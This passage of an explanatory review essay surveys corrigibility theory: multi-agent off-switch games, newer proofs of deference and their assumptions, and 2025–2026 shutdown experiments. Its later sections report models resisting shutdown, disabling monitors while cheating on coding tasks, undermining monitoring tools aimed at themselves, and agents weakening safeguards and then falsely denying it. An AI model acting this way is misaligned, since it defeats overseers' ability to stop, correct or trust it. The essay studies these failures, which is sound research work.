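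The prediction also depends on what the machines know about each other. Machine 2 would defer if it expected machine 1 to defer. It launches only because it knows machine 1's beliefs well enough to predict that machine 1 will launch, whereas real machines might have to guess each other's beliefs.

For some beliefs, the 40/60 rule has no pure equilibrium. The group then meets neither the paper's definition of corrigible nor its definition of incorrigible, and the analysis doesn't predict what the machines will do. Only the positive theorem covers groups of more than two machines, so it is unclear whether failures become more or less common in larger groups.

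Agrawal and colleagues exclude projects in which actions have value only when taken together. They say in a footnote that individually corrigible machines would cause no problem in such projects, but their principle seems to imply the opposite. If the joint action's value has a mean and standard deviation of 1, and machine 2 acts, then machine 1's marginal contribution is well above the limit of 0.5, so machine 1 acts without asking.

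### Rival machines

An earlier version of the paper has a different example, in which two nations use AI systems to respond to cyber threats. The systems have separate payoffs. Each gets 6 if both wait for human approval and 3 if both act. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. When its rival is switched off, a system gets 5 by waiting and 4 by acting, so it is individually corrigible.

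This game has two equilibria, one in which both systems wait and one in which both act, and the group is incorrigible in the second. Agrawal and colleagues note that the game lies outside their main framework. The failure also has a different cause. A system that waits loses ground to a rival that acts, even if its own overseer never errs. This failure may be easier to fix, because each system would wait if it expected the other to wait, whereas machine 1 in the advertising example launches even if it is sure that machine 2 will defer.

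Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, had already studied two machines that can each take one of two actions or ask a human to choose the action. The machines are unsure which of two payoff tables applies. The human makes the best choice for a machine with probability p and the worst choice otherwise. The pair counts as corrigible only if the sole equilibrium is for both machines to ask.

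One of the paper's two special cases requires both machines to ask. If each machine has an action in each table that is best whatever the other does, both become more willing to ask as the human becomes more reliable, just as a single machine would. But if one of the tables resembles rock-paper-scissors, where each machine's best action depends on the other's, then for some beliefs a machine asks more often as the human becomes less reliable.

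This reversal might not hold in a version of the model with consistent payoffs. In the rock-paper-scissors table, the two machines' payoffs always add up to 5. But if both ask a perfectly reliable human, each gets 4, as if its own favourite outcome had happened, although no pair of actions would produce both outcomes.

In the other special case, a defender can ask the human and an attacker can't. As in the single-machine game, uncertainty gives the defender a reason to ask a perfectly reliable human, but not one who answers at random. These results hold because the attacker doesn't know that anyone is advising the defender. It can't change its strategy in response, so the defender can treat the attacker as part of the environment.

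### Learning from another machine's interruptions

A related problem arises when machines learn by trial and error. A single learner is "safely interruptible" if interruptions during training don't change the policy it eventually learns. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-run reward of each action, has this property if it explores enough. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) showed that a group of such learners can fail to be safely interruptible.

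In one example, Adam and Bob are passengers in two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in front. Adam often takes control and brakes, which slows both cars, but he doesn't brake when Bob's car is too close because he fears a collision. Bob's car learns that it can go faster by following too closely. Adam's brake still works, but he is now afraid to use it, even if there is snow on the road.

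The problem occurs when each machine sees only its own actions. Suppose two machines choose 0 or 1 and earn a reward when they match. Machine B would normally choose 0, but its operator forces it to choose 1 in nine rounds out of ten. Machine A finds that 0 earns a reward only a tenth of the time, so it learns to choose 1, which is wrong once the interruptions stop. If A could see B's actions, it would learn the value of each combination, which the interruptions don't change.

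El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore propose telling every machine when any of them has been interrupted, so they can all discard that round. They proved that this restores the guarantee in their model, where interruptions don't depend on how a round turns out. If people interrupted only when a particular bad result was about to occur, discarding those rounds could teach the machines that the result never happens. The theorem also covers only what the machines learn, so a machine that ignores interruptions while learning might still gain by preventing them.

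### Several humans with different preferences

In an assistance game, a human has every reason to give the machine accurate information, because the two share a payoff. This is no longer true if the machine serves several people who want different things. It may try to maximise the sum of their payoffs, but each person cares about her own.

A robot can find it hard to serve a group even when everyone in it is honest. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that watches people choose among options and then chooses for the group. If it serves one person who almost never errs, it soon learns her favourite and loses nothing from then on, but with several such people it can go on losing value in every round. Suppose Alice values option A at 0.6 and C at 0.4, Bob values B at 0.6 and C at 0.4, and everything else is worth 0 to them. C is best for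 the pair, with a total of 0.8, but neither ever chooses it. Their accuracy is part of the problem, since occasional mistakes would reveal that both like C almost as much as their favourite.

People may also misrepresent what they want. Gibbard's theorem, a result about voting, implies that this is possible under any rule that gives more than one person influence and allows more than two outcomes. In a second paper with the main title *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) propose learning from choices that have real consequences for the people who make them.

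Suppose Alice values A at 0.5, B at 0.4 and C at 0.1, and the robot picks whichever option gets the most votes. One of the other two voters votes for B and the other votes for C. If Alice votes honestly for A, all three options tie, and a random pick is worth 0.33 to her on average. If she votes for B, it wins and she gets 0.4, so she does better by lying.

Now suppose she has to vote by taking an option for herself, and this matters to her as much as the robot's later choice. Taking A is worth 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83, while taking B is worth 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, so she votes honestly. With three voters and three options, 1/9 of possible preferences now give a voter a reason to lie, down from 1/3. This protection weakens if the robot will act many times from one demonstration, because the demonstration then matters less to her than the robot's later actions.

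Ratings of a language model's answers usually have no such consequences for the rater. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) proved that one strategic rater can make the trained policy almost arbitrarily bad under an existing method for combining ratings. In their example, she exaggerates her preference about a feature that neither she nor anyone else really cares about. They also proved that with k raters, any method that never rewards lying achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/k of the best possible welfare.

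Their alternative estimates each rater's preferences separately and then takes the median for each feature, with an allowance for uncertainty. One person can't move a median far by exaggerating. A small incentive to lie remains, but it shrinks as each rater makes more comparisons, as long as these cover the possible policies well. The method also requires a policy that can vary each feature independently, which real trade-offs often prevent.

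People may also disagree about facts. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) describes a robot that will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake is red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it is green. If the robot gives the whole cake to whoever is right, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, more than the 20 from an even split. A robot that maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities cannot follow this policy, because the policy requires the weights to depend on whose prediction comes true.

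Both prefer this arrangement in advance, but whatever the colour, it gives one of them 30 and the other nothing, a lower total than the 40 they would get from an even split. Critch and Russell assume that each knows the other's beliefs but doesn't change their own in response, which may be unrealistic for people who can talk.

The arrangement also works only if the loser can't overrule the robot. If the cake is red, Bob would gain 20 by ordering an even split, but Alice agreed to the bet only because she expected the robot to honour it. An instruction to defer to "the human" doesn't determine whether the robot should obey Bob. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes such conflicts as partly a governance question, since someone has to decide whose interests come first.

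## Newer proofs of corrigibility and what they assume

In the off-switch game, the machine defers only because it learns something about U from the human's answer. The reversals in the earlier sections either weaken that reason or outweigh it. Several theorists have since looked for a guarantee that doesn't depend on this reason. One proposal rewards the machine for asking, another makes the machine's incentives change with the human's, and a third makes the machine maximize only its current reward.

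### When obedience is enough

Carey and Everitt defined what such a guarantee would have to deliver. They call a machine "shutdown instructable" if it is obedient, is cautious and keeps the human vigilant. A machine is cautious if shutting it down does no harm on average. A human is vigilant if she orders a shutdown whenever, on the information she has, continuing would be worse, even if she also orders unnecessary ones.

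Such a machine is provably beneficial. Whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, the human orders the machine to stop, and it does. In every other case, she gets at least the value of stopping. Her average value is therefore no lower than if she always stopped the machine, and caution ensures that the average value of always stopping is not negative.

Without the requirement of caution, a machine could make itself so indispensable that even a vigilant human would never switch it off. The definition still permits some manipulation. In one example, a machine cures cancer but also manipulates people into giving it more computing power. A vigilant human lets it continue because that is better overall than stopping it.

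These definitions describe a good outcome but not how to build a system that achieves it. Carey and Everitt gave a formal example of failure for each of the main earlier methods, including utility indifference and assistance games. They concluded in 2023 that no algorithm yet gave a system the incentive to accept correction across plausible toy examples.

### Five ranked objectives

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) rewards the machine directly for deferring. The machine maximises a weighted sum of five separate objectives. The weights below are one set that meets the theorem's conditions if task rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the low-impact score is either 0 or −1.

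| Objective | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | 1 for asking and waiting, −1 for acting alone or switching itself off | 7 |
| Access to the switch | 0 if the switch is as likely to work as before, down to −1 if not | 5 |
| Truthfulness | 1 if every statement is true, −1 otherwise | 4 |
| Low impact | 0 if the move leaves a set of other goals as achievable as before, down to −1 | 3 |
| The task | Its value to the human, between −B and B | 1 |

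The setting is a single round of the partially observable off-switch game, with the addition that the machine can send messages. Write α₁ to α₅ for the weights in order, and c for the size of the smallest possible low-impact penalty. The weights must decrease down the list and satisfy three conditions:

- α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅
- α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅
- α₄ > 2Bα₅/c

Nayebi proved that every optimal policy then asks before acting, preserves access to the switch, makes only true statements and has the least possible impact. It pursues the task only within those limits.

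The proof compares the worst case for asking with the best case for acting alone. With the weights in the table, a machine that asks scores at least 7 − 4 − 3 − 1 = −1, even if it lies, has a large impact and does the task as badly as possible. A machine that acts alone scores at most −7 + 4 + 1 = −2, so asking always scores higher. Similar comparisons show that telling the truth beats lying and that low impact beats high impact.

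This argument doesn't depend on the human's answer, so the result holds however often she errs and whatever each player knows. This removes the reversals that Garber and colleagues found, in which telling the human more made the machine ask less. But it also removes any reason for the machine to distinguish a good overseer from a bad one, so it would defer to the toddler in the self-driving car. It would also ask about every mug and cushion, like Freedman and Gleave's household robot, because the penalty for asking is part of the task reward, which can never outweigh deference.

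The proof for the low-impact objective depends on the less obvious assumption that the machine can always send a truthful message that leads to no impact. The proof substitutes such a message for any message that leads to one. But useful work usually changes something. If the impact measures count the task's own effects, the machine could score better by truthfully talking people out of the task. Designers would have to choose measures that ignore the intended effects but still count the harmful ones.

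Truthfulness also doesn't prevent the machine from steering the human. It picks the truthful, low-impact message that leads to the highest expected task reward, given how she is likely to respond. If that reward contains Carey's sign error, the machine would select true facts that win her approval for a harmful action. In a 2026 version of the paper, Nayebi replies that the low-impact objective blocks truthful statements that mislead people towards irreversible outcomes. This works only if the impact measures cover those outcomes.

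Perfect deference doesn't guarantee that the human benefits. In Nayebi's example, an action is worth −2 to the human, shutdown is worth −1, and she approves every request. The machine meets all the single-round requirements, but the human still gets −2. To rule this out, Nayebi adds two assumptions from Carey and Everitt, vigilance and caution, and their theorem then implies that the human's average payoff is non-negative.

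### How accurate the objectives must be

A real machine would have to learn these objectives and would plan imperfectly. Nayebi's second theorem limits the chance that the machine acts alone, switches itself off, lies or has an avoidable impact:

Pr(failure) ≤ C × (planning error + 4 × model error)

C is the sum of 1/Δ₁, 1/Δ₂ and 1/Δ₃. Each Δᵢ is a safety margin, the least that the machine gains by asking, by telling the truth or by keeping its impact low. (These margins are unrelated to Δ, the incentive to defer.) With the weights in the table, the margins are 1, 3 and 1, so C is 7/3. The bound guarantees a failure rate of at most 1 per cent only if the errors in brackets add up to no more than about 0.004, on a scale where the machine's total score runs from −20 to 12. Actual failures might be much rarer than the bound allows.

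The paper's abstract describes the model error as a mean-squared error, which is an average. The theorem makes the much stronger assumption that the learned score is close to the true one in every possible history, including those that never came up in training. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a machine that has learned deference well in ordinary situations but badly in one rare situation.

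Nayebi's approach therefore changes which errors are dangerous. The machine will still ask even if the task reward is badly wrong, as long as the designer correctly specified the task reward's limits and the safety objectives. Deference may well be easier to specify than everything people value. Low impact and access to the switch are harder to specify than deference, because they require predictions about the world.

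### Why the guarantee weakens over many rounds

In the multi-round version, the machine adds up its scores but multiplies each round's score by a discount factor γ for every round of delay. Any helper that it creates inherits the same five objectives. The theorem now requires each safety margin to exceed

2M × γ/(1 − γ)

where M is a limit on how far one round's total score can be from zero in either direction, calculated as α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅.

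The proof needs this condition because the reward for deference can itself become a reason to avoid shutdown. Suppose the human would switch the machine off if it asked in this round but would approve every later request, and the machine scores nothing for deference once it is off. With the weights in the table, acting alone lowers its score by at most 24 in this round. If γ is 0.9, the later rewards for asking are worth 7 × 0.9/0.1 = 63, so the machine would bypass the human in this round to keep earning them.

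Nayebi says in an appendix that suitable weights exist whenever γ is below 1/3, at least if the low-impact penalty is all-or-nothing. But that calculation raises one weight at a time and leaves out that the higher weights must then rise too, to preserve the ranking, which increases M. In the best case, the weights are close to 2, 1, 1, 1 and 0. The margins are then 1 and M is 5, so the condition becomes 1 > 10γ/(1 − γ). This requires γ to be below 1/11, meaning that a reward in the next round counts for less than an eleventh of the same reward now. For machines with a higher γ, Nayebi suggests clipping the rewards, but clipping the safety scores would shrink the margins as well.

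If the machine learns and plans perfectly, the theorem puts the chance of failure at zero. With any error, the bound contains the factor

1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γ^(T−1)

for a game of T rounds. At γ = 1/11, this factor is 133 for three rounds and about 2.6 billion for ten. A machine that discounts so steeply can neglect the later rounds almost completely and still have a nearly optimal plan.

Two other parts of the theorem guarantee very little. The first uses a meter that runs from 0 (full human control) to 1 (complete loss of control). If none of the listed failures occurs, the chance that the meter ever exceeds λ in T rounds is at most e^(−λ²/2T), which is 99.6 per cent for λ = 0.9 and 100 rounds. The second guarantees that the human benefits if the errors are small enough. But its formula allows a positive error only if the average task reward in every safe round exceeds B, which is impossible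 because B is the maximum.

An attacker might also rewrite the objectives. Nayebi proved that no program can decide, for every machine and environment, whether the machine will ever violate corrigibility. To see why, take any computer program and build a machine that idles until the program finishes and then misbehaves. Anyone who could always tell whether such a machine was safe could also tell whether any program ever finishes, which is impossible. Checking a limited number of steps is feasible, but the proposed test passes a machine if the estimated rate of violations is below one quarter, so it could approve a machine that misbehaves in a tenth of its runs.

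The 2025 version of the paper describes the framework as implementable and suggests how to measure each objective in current language models. The 2026 version says the results are not "a turn-key solution for current LLMs".

### When acting alone does no harm

If asking has drawbacks, the machine should sometimes act alone. In *The Oversight Game*, William Overman and Mohsen Bayati study when this is safe for the human. They leave an existing AI system unchanged and add a control layer. At each step, the system proposes an action. The layer chooses whether to act or ask, while the human chooses whether to trust or oversee. If the layer asks and she oversees, she can replace the action or shut the system down. In the other three cases, the proposal goes ahead. She can't override the layer when it chooses to act, so her safety depends on its incentive to ask.

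The main theorem applies to a Markov potential game. In such a game, a single function Φ tracks both players' incentives. When one player changes its policy and the other doesn't, the first player's expected payoff changes by exactly as much as Φ. The human's payoff can then be written as

V = Φ + D

where D may depend on the machine's policy but not on hers. The theorem also needs an "ask-burden" assumption, which says that D does not fall when the machine switches from asking to acting. It rules out cases where being asked has some separate benefit for her.

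Under these two conditions, if the machine does at least as well by acting as by asking in some situation, switching from asking to acting leaves the human at least as well off too. The machine's gain equals the change in Φ, so Φ does not fall. D does not fall either, so their sum does not fall. The result also covers a series of such switches, as long as the machine does at least as well after each one.

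The theorem holds for any human policy, however poor, because it compares the machine's acting with its asking given how the human actually behaves. This guarantee is much weaker than safety, since someone who approves everything gets no protection from being asked and so loses nothing when the machine stops asking.

These proofs depend heavily on their conditions. The simplest way to meet them is to give both players the same reward, so that anything that helps the machine helps the human by definition. Another version allows different rewards and lets the human respond to a question only by trusting the machine or shutting it down. But it assumes that letting the action go ahead is worth at least as much to the human as to the machine. This excludes the case an off switch is meant for, in which the machine overvalues a harmful action.

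Suppose the two rewards share a common part and each player's private part is never larger than κ. If the machine benefits from switching from asking to acting, the human loses at most 4κ/(1 − γ) from the switch. With κ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, this limit is 40, so small differences in incentives could add up to a large loss for the human over a long period.

The designer defines the shared reward by listing the unsafe actions and setting one penalty for each violation and another for asking and overseeing. If any policy avoids every listed action, the one that does so with the least oversight is stable, meaning that neither player alone can reduce the oversight penalty without risking a violation. This guarantee covers only the listed actions.

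Overman and Bayati tested the idea in a grid world where the system's usual route crossed three patches of lava. The penalty was 50 for a violation and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing, so oversight that removed a risk entirely was worthwhile whenever the chance of a violation was above 0.4 per cent. The overseer only picked safe moves at random, but the trained pair still reached the goal without touching lava. In a second test, two language models played the machine and the human in simulated office and household tasks. The machine asked at 99.4 per cent of the risky points and 3.9 per cent of the safe ones. The model playing the human had trained on the same reward as the machine, so the test does not show how well the method works when a real person makes mistakes.

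### A goal that accepts its own replacement

Rubi Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* changes a goal that may be wrong so that a machine pursuing it accepts corrections. The machine is first given a way to refuse any update, including a shutdown, without penalty. Its reward for an action is the long-run value, predicted under the original goal, of taking that action while refusing all updates. It receives this reward whether or not it refuses, plus a small bonus if it accepts. It collects the reward as soon as it chooses, before the action takes effect, and gives no weight to later rewards.

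Suppose a machine wants to reach a target worth 10. On the direct path, it has a 50 per cent chance of receiving a shutdown request. It can prevent the request by taking a detour to a button, which costs 1. With a bonus of 0.1, its choices have these values:

| Choice | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Go straight, accept shutdown | 5 | 10.1 |
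| Take the detour, refuse shutdown | 9 | 9 |
| Take the detour, accept shutdown | 9 | 9.1 |

Because the machine can refuse freely, the detour wastes effort, and the bonus then makes accepting better than refusing. Hudson proved that this works for any goal that does not include its own preservation. The transformed goal also performs as well as the original until the first request for an update, provided the world responds to the machine's actions the same way whichever goal the machine has.

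Unlike the off-switch theorem, this result doesn't require a machine that is trying to serve the human. A machine with Carey's sign error would still accept a shutdown order. But the machine must learn to ignore later rewards, because otherwise it regains a reason to protect its goal. Hudson thinks it is reasonable to treat this short-sightedness as the default in training, but doesn't prove that training would produce it.

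Under the theorem, the machine has no motive to prevent updates, but its actions can still prevent them as a side effect. If the detour scores the same as the direct route, the machine has no preference between them, as Hudson notes. If the detour scores 0.01 higher for some unrelated reason, the machine prefers it under the transformed goal, and the human loses her chance to send the order. Utility indifference failed in the same way in Carey's game.

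The machine also plans as if it will refuse every update, so it has no reason to prepare for being stopped and might start something that is dangerous to abandon halfway. Hudson leaves this problem to the original goal, which would have to include Carey and Everitt's caution. The machine also accepts mistaken or malicious updates as readily as good ones if they come through the approved channel.

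For machines that create other machines, Hudson adds a penalty for creating any that would resist correction, and makes it larger than anything the machine could gain by creating them. Applying the penalty requires a list of the actions that create such machines, which Hudson does not try to define fully.

In the grid world where other trained agents almost never accepted shutdown, agents with the transformed goal shut down in 89 and 92 per cent of runs in two environments. The shutdown request arrived only about 90 per cent of the time, so they accepted nearly every request. Hudson also described the transformed goal to three language models in a prompt. The models had coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and a monitor would shut them down if it caught them. With the prompt, they disabled the monitor in 1 per cent of runs, down from 73 per cent. The prompt made them accept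 correction but did not make them honest, since they still tried to cheat in about 92 per cent of runs.

### Changing what the machine can compare

Other proposals change how the machine ranks outcomes. As *Corrigibility Transformation* describes it, Elliott Thornley's 2025 proposal has the machine compare only histories of equal length, so a longer life never counts as better or worse than a shorter one. Spending resources to block the off switch leaves the machine with less in each equal-length comparison, so it doesn't do so. Hudson objects that the method can reduce performance. Hudson also argues that it does not fully secure corrigibility, because it treats even a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown order as certain.

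In their December 2025 paper, Benavoli and colleagues argue that a safe machine needs both incomplete preferences, which allow for options that a person can't rank, and non-Archimedean utilities. With ordinary, Archimedean utilities, enough small gains can outweigh any loss. Under their proposal, no amount of success at the task can outweigh disobeying a shutdown instruction.

Benavoli and colleagues want the machine to prefer shutdown only when the human has asked for it. If its preference didn't depend on what the human says, the machine would have a reason to cause or prevent the press of the shutdown button, like the agent that Soares and colleagues studied. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that this simple rule is hard to learn from data about people's preferences.

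Nayebi's weights achieve something similar to strict priority with ordinary numbers, which is possible only because the task reward has a maximum. Strict priority doesn't need a maximum, but when outcomes are uncertain, it lets the task matter only if two plans are exactly equally likely to result in obedience. If one plan gives a 99.9999 per cent chance of obedience and another gives 99.9998 per cent, the machine must choose the first even if that plan makes the task impossible.

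### The earlier examples again

Several toy examples from earlier sections can be used to test the three main proposals. The entries below are inferences from each model's definitions, not results proved in the papers. The entries assume that each machine has learned its modified goal correctly, apart from any error in the task reward.

| Example | Nayebi | Overman and Bayati, shared reward | Hudson |
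|---|---|---|---|
| Carey's risky route, worth −50 but scored as 54 | Asks first and stops if told | Acts alone unless the route is on the list of unsafe actions | Takes the route but stops if told |
| A detour that avoids the off switch and pays 0.01 | Asks first | Acts alone unless the detour is on the list | Takes it |
| A toddler who wants the car to stop on a motorway | Stops | Learns not to ask the toddler | Stops |
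| Two machines with advertising campaigns | Both ask | No theorem for more than two players | Both launch but stop if told |

In the advertising example, both of Nayebi's machines ask because asking is best whatever the other machine does, as long as the payoffs stay within the assumed limits. The same would hold if the other machine were a rival that never asked. The human would then keep control of her own machine, but while it waited she could fall behind the rival.

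No proposal gives a satisfactory answer in every row. Nayebi's machine comes closest if the aim is human control, but it stops on the motorway. Overman and Bayati's machine handles the toddler well because it weighs whether oversight helps, but this also leads it to act alone when its list of dangers is incomplete. Carey and Everitt's conclusion from 2023 therefore still holds for these examples.

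Nayebi's and Hudson's proofs no longer derive obedience from the machine's beliefs about what the human wants. Errors in those beliefs caused most of the failures in the earlier sections, and neither proof requires the designer to eliminate them. The designer must instead get other things right, such as what counts as disabling a switch, how much weight the machine gives the future, and which of its actions create new agents.

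## What tests on trained AI systems add

The proofs so far describe a machine that has explicit beliefs and picks the action with the highest expected payoff. Developers build language models by adjusting a network's parameters until its outputs score well in training, without writing down a prior over human preferences or a payoff for being switched off. A trained model may still behave as if it had both, but only experiments can show whether it does.

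Two 2025 papers suggest that the resemblance between trained AI systems and the players in toy models is uneven. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* includes a game in which the player opens any number of 100 boxes, one of which hides a bomb that wipes out the winnings. Opening k boxes pays k with probability (100 − k)/100, so the expected payoff is highest at 50. DeepSeek and Qwen mostly opened 50, while GPT and Llama were more cautious than human players. *Beyond Mimicry* looked for consistent trade-offs in choices that involved threats to the model, such as shutdown or oversight. In one version, GPT-5's choices showed a clear trend when the threat was shutdown but no significant trend when it was oversight.

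### Predictions that a test could check

The formulas for Δ, the incentive to defer, imply that a machine should defer more when it is less certain what the human wants, and less when the human makes more mistakes, when asking has greater drawbacks, or when it expects a better outcome from carrying on. Benavoli and colleagues make the sharpest prediction, that only an uncertain machine will leave its off switch working when its overseer is fallible.

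To test this directly, an experimenter would have to change how unsure a model is about a person's wishes while holding everything else fixed. That is difficult with a language model because its beliefs are not written down anywhere. A vaguer prompt may make the model less sure of the person's goals, but also less sure whether she means for it to stop.

### The 2025 shutdown experiments

Doubt about what the person meant mattered a great deal in the best-known experiment on shutdown, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research. As Thorstad recounts, they gave 13 models a series of maths problems. Partway through, the model received a message saying that its next request for a problem would shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

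An instruction to allow shutdown cut the rate to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 per cent when the researchers told it that this instruction took priority over any other.

Some people saw a survival drive in such results. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* tested a simpler explanation, that the models had two conflicting instructions and didn't know which came first. The team ran a similar set-up 1,000 times in each condition with Gemini 2.5 Pro:

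| Condition | Runs with immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Original instructions, with no advance mention of shutdown | 7% |
| Advance notice that a shutdown message may come and the model must comply | 84% |
| Statement that allowing shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the task is finished | 100% |

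The 7 per cent figure overstates the model's resistance, because the team counted any other next step as non-compliance, even an attempt to submit its answers early. The instructions that gave shutdown priority also ended resistance in o3 and o4-mini, in tests of 500 runs.

A commenter on the post objected that this doesn't remove the worry, because the models had still worked out that shutdown would get in the way of their goal and had only given explicit instructions more weight. One of the researchers replied that the results required only a narrow version of this reasoning, in which a model resists because shutdown would interrupt the task it has just been given. The control with the finished task can't distinguish this narrow reasoning from confusion, since under either explanation a model would have no reason to resist once the work is done.

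The warning about replacement is better evidence against a strong survival drive if the models believed it, but they may not have. In a third of the non-compliant runs under the original instructions, Gemini's written reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

The evidence therefore supports the original observation but not its most dramatic interpretation. In a small replication published by Bluedot, o4-mini resisted shutdown in about 15 per cent of 100 runs, compared with 23 per cent in Palisade's experiment. With the clarified instructions, it resisted in none of 100 runs. Zero failures in 100 runs is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 per cent, and zero in 1,000 with a rate of up to 0.3 per cent. Thorstad adds that the task involved no significant harm, so the experiment is weak evidence about what a model would do if continuing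 were catastrophic.

These results do not contradict the off-switch game, because they involve a different kind of uncertainty. In the game, the machine knows exactly what "stop" means, and it defers more when it is less certain that its action is good. In the experiments, models complied least when their instructions left the most room for doubt. They had little reason to question the value of solving maths problems, but they could reasonably doubt that anyone really wanted them to stop. This second doubt is closer to Neth's misleading answers, which weaken a machine's reason to defer.

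### Orders that a model can verify

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of doubt on seven newer models. They took records of AI agents (models that use tools over many steps) working on software tasks, inserted a shutdown request, and recorded whether the model stopped, postponed, refused, or first asked for a check of the request's digital signature. They ran 63,000 tests, covering seven models, 150 tasks, six wordings of the request and ten positions in each record.

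The models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of tests on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and in 3.6 per cent of those on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks. On recorded sessions with real developers, the figure was 1.4 per cent.

In a smaller set of runs, Biyani and colleagues removed the signature check. They also hid unauthorised shutdown requests in files that the agents read during Terminal-Bench tasks. The right response was to carry on with the task.

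| Model | Non-compliance with the check | Non-compliance without it | Stopped for a hidden request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

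The Terminal-Bench figures in the table broadly fit the idea that an order counts only as far as the machine can trust it. Six of the seven models complied more often when they could check the source, and DeepSeek's small difference in the other direction is within the margin of error. Without the check, Fable 5 and Qwen ignored nearly all the hidden requests but also many genuine ones, while Gemini obeyed nearly all the genuine requests and most of the hidden ones. The original game has no trade-off between obeying genuine requests and ignoring hidden ones, because only the human can press the switch.

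But distrust can't be the whole explanation, because 61 per cent of the non-compliant responses in the developer sessions came after the check had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some models put the unfinished task first. Others misread the request. When Kimi K3 was told to stop because the budget was running out, it took this as a reason to finish quickly.

The repeated version of the off-switch game suggests that a machine has the most to lose from shutdown early on, when most of its work lies ahead. Non-compliance did not consistently follow this pattern. It rose towards the end of the records on SWE-bench, from 0.3 to 1.2 per cent, peaked in the middle on Terminal-Bench, and stayed roughly level in the developer sessions. This is a weak test of the prediction, because a message's position in a record is a poor measure of how much work remains.

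The experiment also starts after somebody has ordered a shutdown. As Biyani and colleagues point out, an agent that manipulated its operator into never ordering one would get a perfect score.

### When the agent decides its own fate

*SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the off-switch game because it adapts one of the conditions it varies from that game. In its 142 scenarios, a simulated person hands an agent a decision about itself, such as whether to accept shutdown or give up computing power. Across 15 models and 6,944 episodes, agents acted in 26.4 per cent of cases to prevent, delay or reverse the outcome the person needed. The rate ranged from 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon to 64 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

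The adapted condition is how likely the work is to fail without the agent. When Zhang and colleagues lowered this likelihood, agents blocked the needed outcome significantly less often. The share of episodes in which agents resisted and cited the task as their reason roughly halved, from 12 to about 6 per cent. In the game's terms, lowering the likelihood changes the mean of the agent's belief about U, which is how much it expects to gain by carrying on. The prediction about uncertainty remains untested because it is about the spread of that belief.

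Another result is harder to fit into the game, where the machine shares the human's payoff and so should care what happens to it after shutdown only if this matters to her. Agents blocked the outcome 24 per cent of the time when they faced permanent deletion, but 12 per cent of the time when they faced a restricted mode instead. This may be partly because deletion would deprive the person of a useful assistant, but a more controlled comparison suggests that there are other reasons. Agents helping to build a monitoring tool undermined the work in 21 per cent of episodes when the tool would monitor them, and in 7 per cent when it would monitor another agent or a human employee.

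Other agents seemed to be protecting people. When a person asked a coding agent to uninstall itself and delete its memory, it resisted in 10 per cent of episodes, and in 54 per cent when the memory held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. A machine that shared the clinic's payoff might well resist too.

The overall rate also depends on what counts as resistance. Claude Haiku 5.5's rate was 61 per cent, but in 43 per cent of the cases counted as resistance, it handed the decision back to the person. This would be deference in the off-switch game, but Zhang and colleagues count it as delay because the person had already delegated the decision. They accept that handing it back can be reasonable.

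Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate of self-preservation here, but it disobeyed only about 1 per cent of the verifiable orders on Terminal-Bench. A model that obeys a direct order to stop may therefore still choose not to stop when the decision is its own. The act-at-once move in the off-switch game concerns this kind of decision, which obedience tests do not measure.

### Instructions read as permission

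Failures of oversight also occur outside experiments. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports two incidents from OpenAI's internal coding work in October 2026. In both, the agent considered whether to preserve the safeguards that monitored it, then took routine instructions as permission to weaken them. One agent later told its user, falsely, that it had not weakened them.

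Of the mechanisms in the toy models, this most resembles learning preferences with a wrong model of people. Someone who gives a routine coding instruction is probably not thinking about the monitor, so her instruction is no evidence that she wants it weakened. A machine that assumes she has considered every consequence will wrongly infer that she approves. Chan and colleagues' robot made a similar mistake when it assumed that a short-sighted person had considered a distant reward. Once a machine is confident that it has permission, even a small drawback to asking is enough to make it go ahead without doing so.

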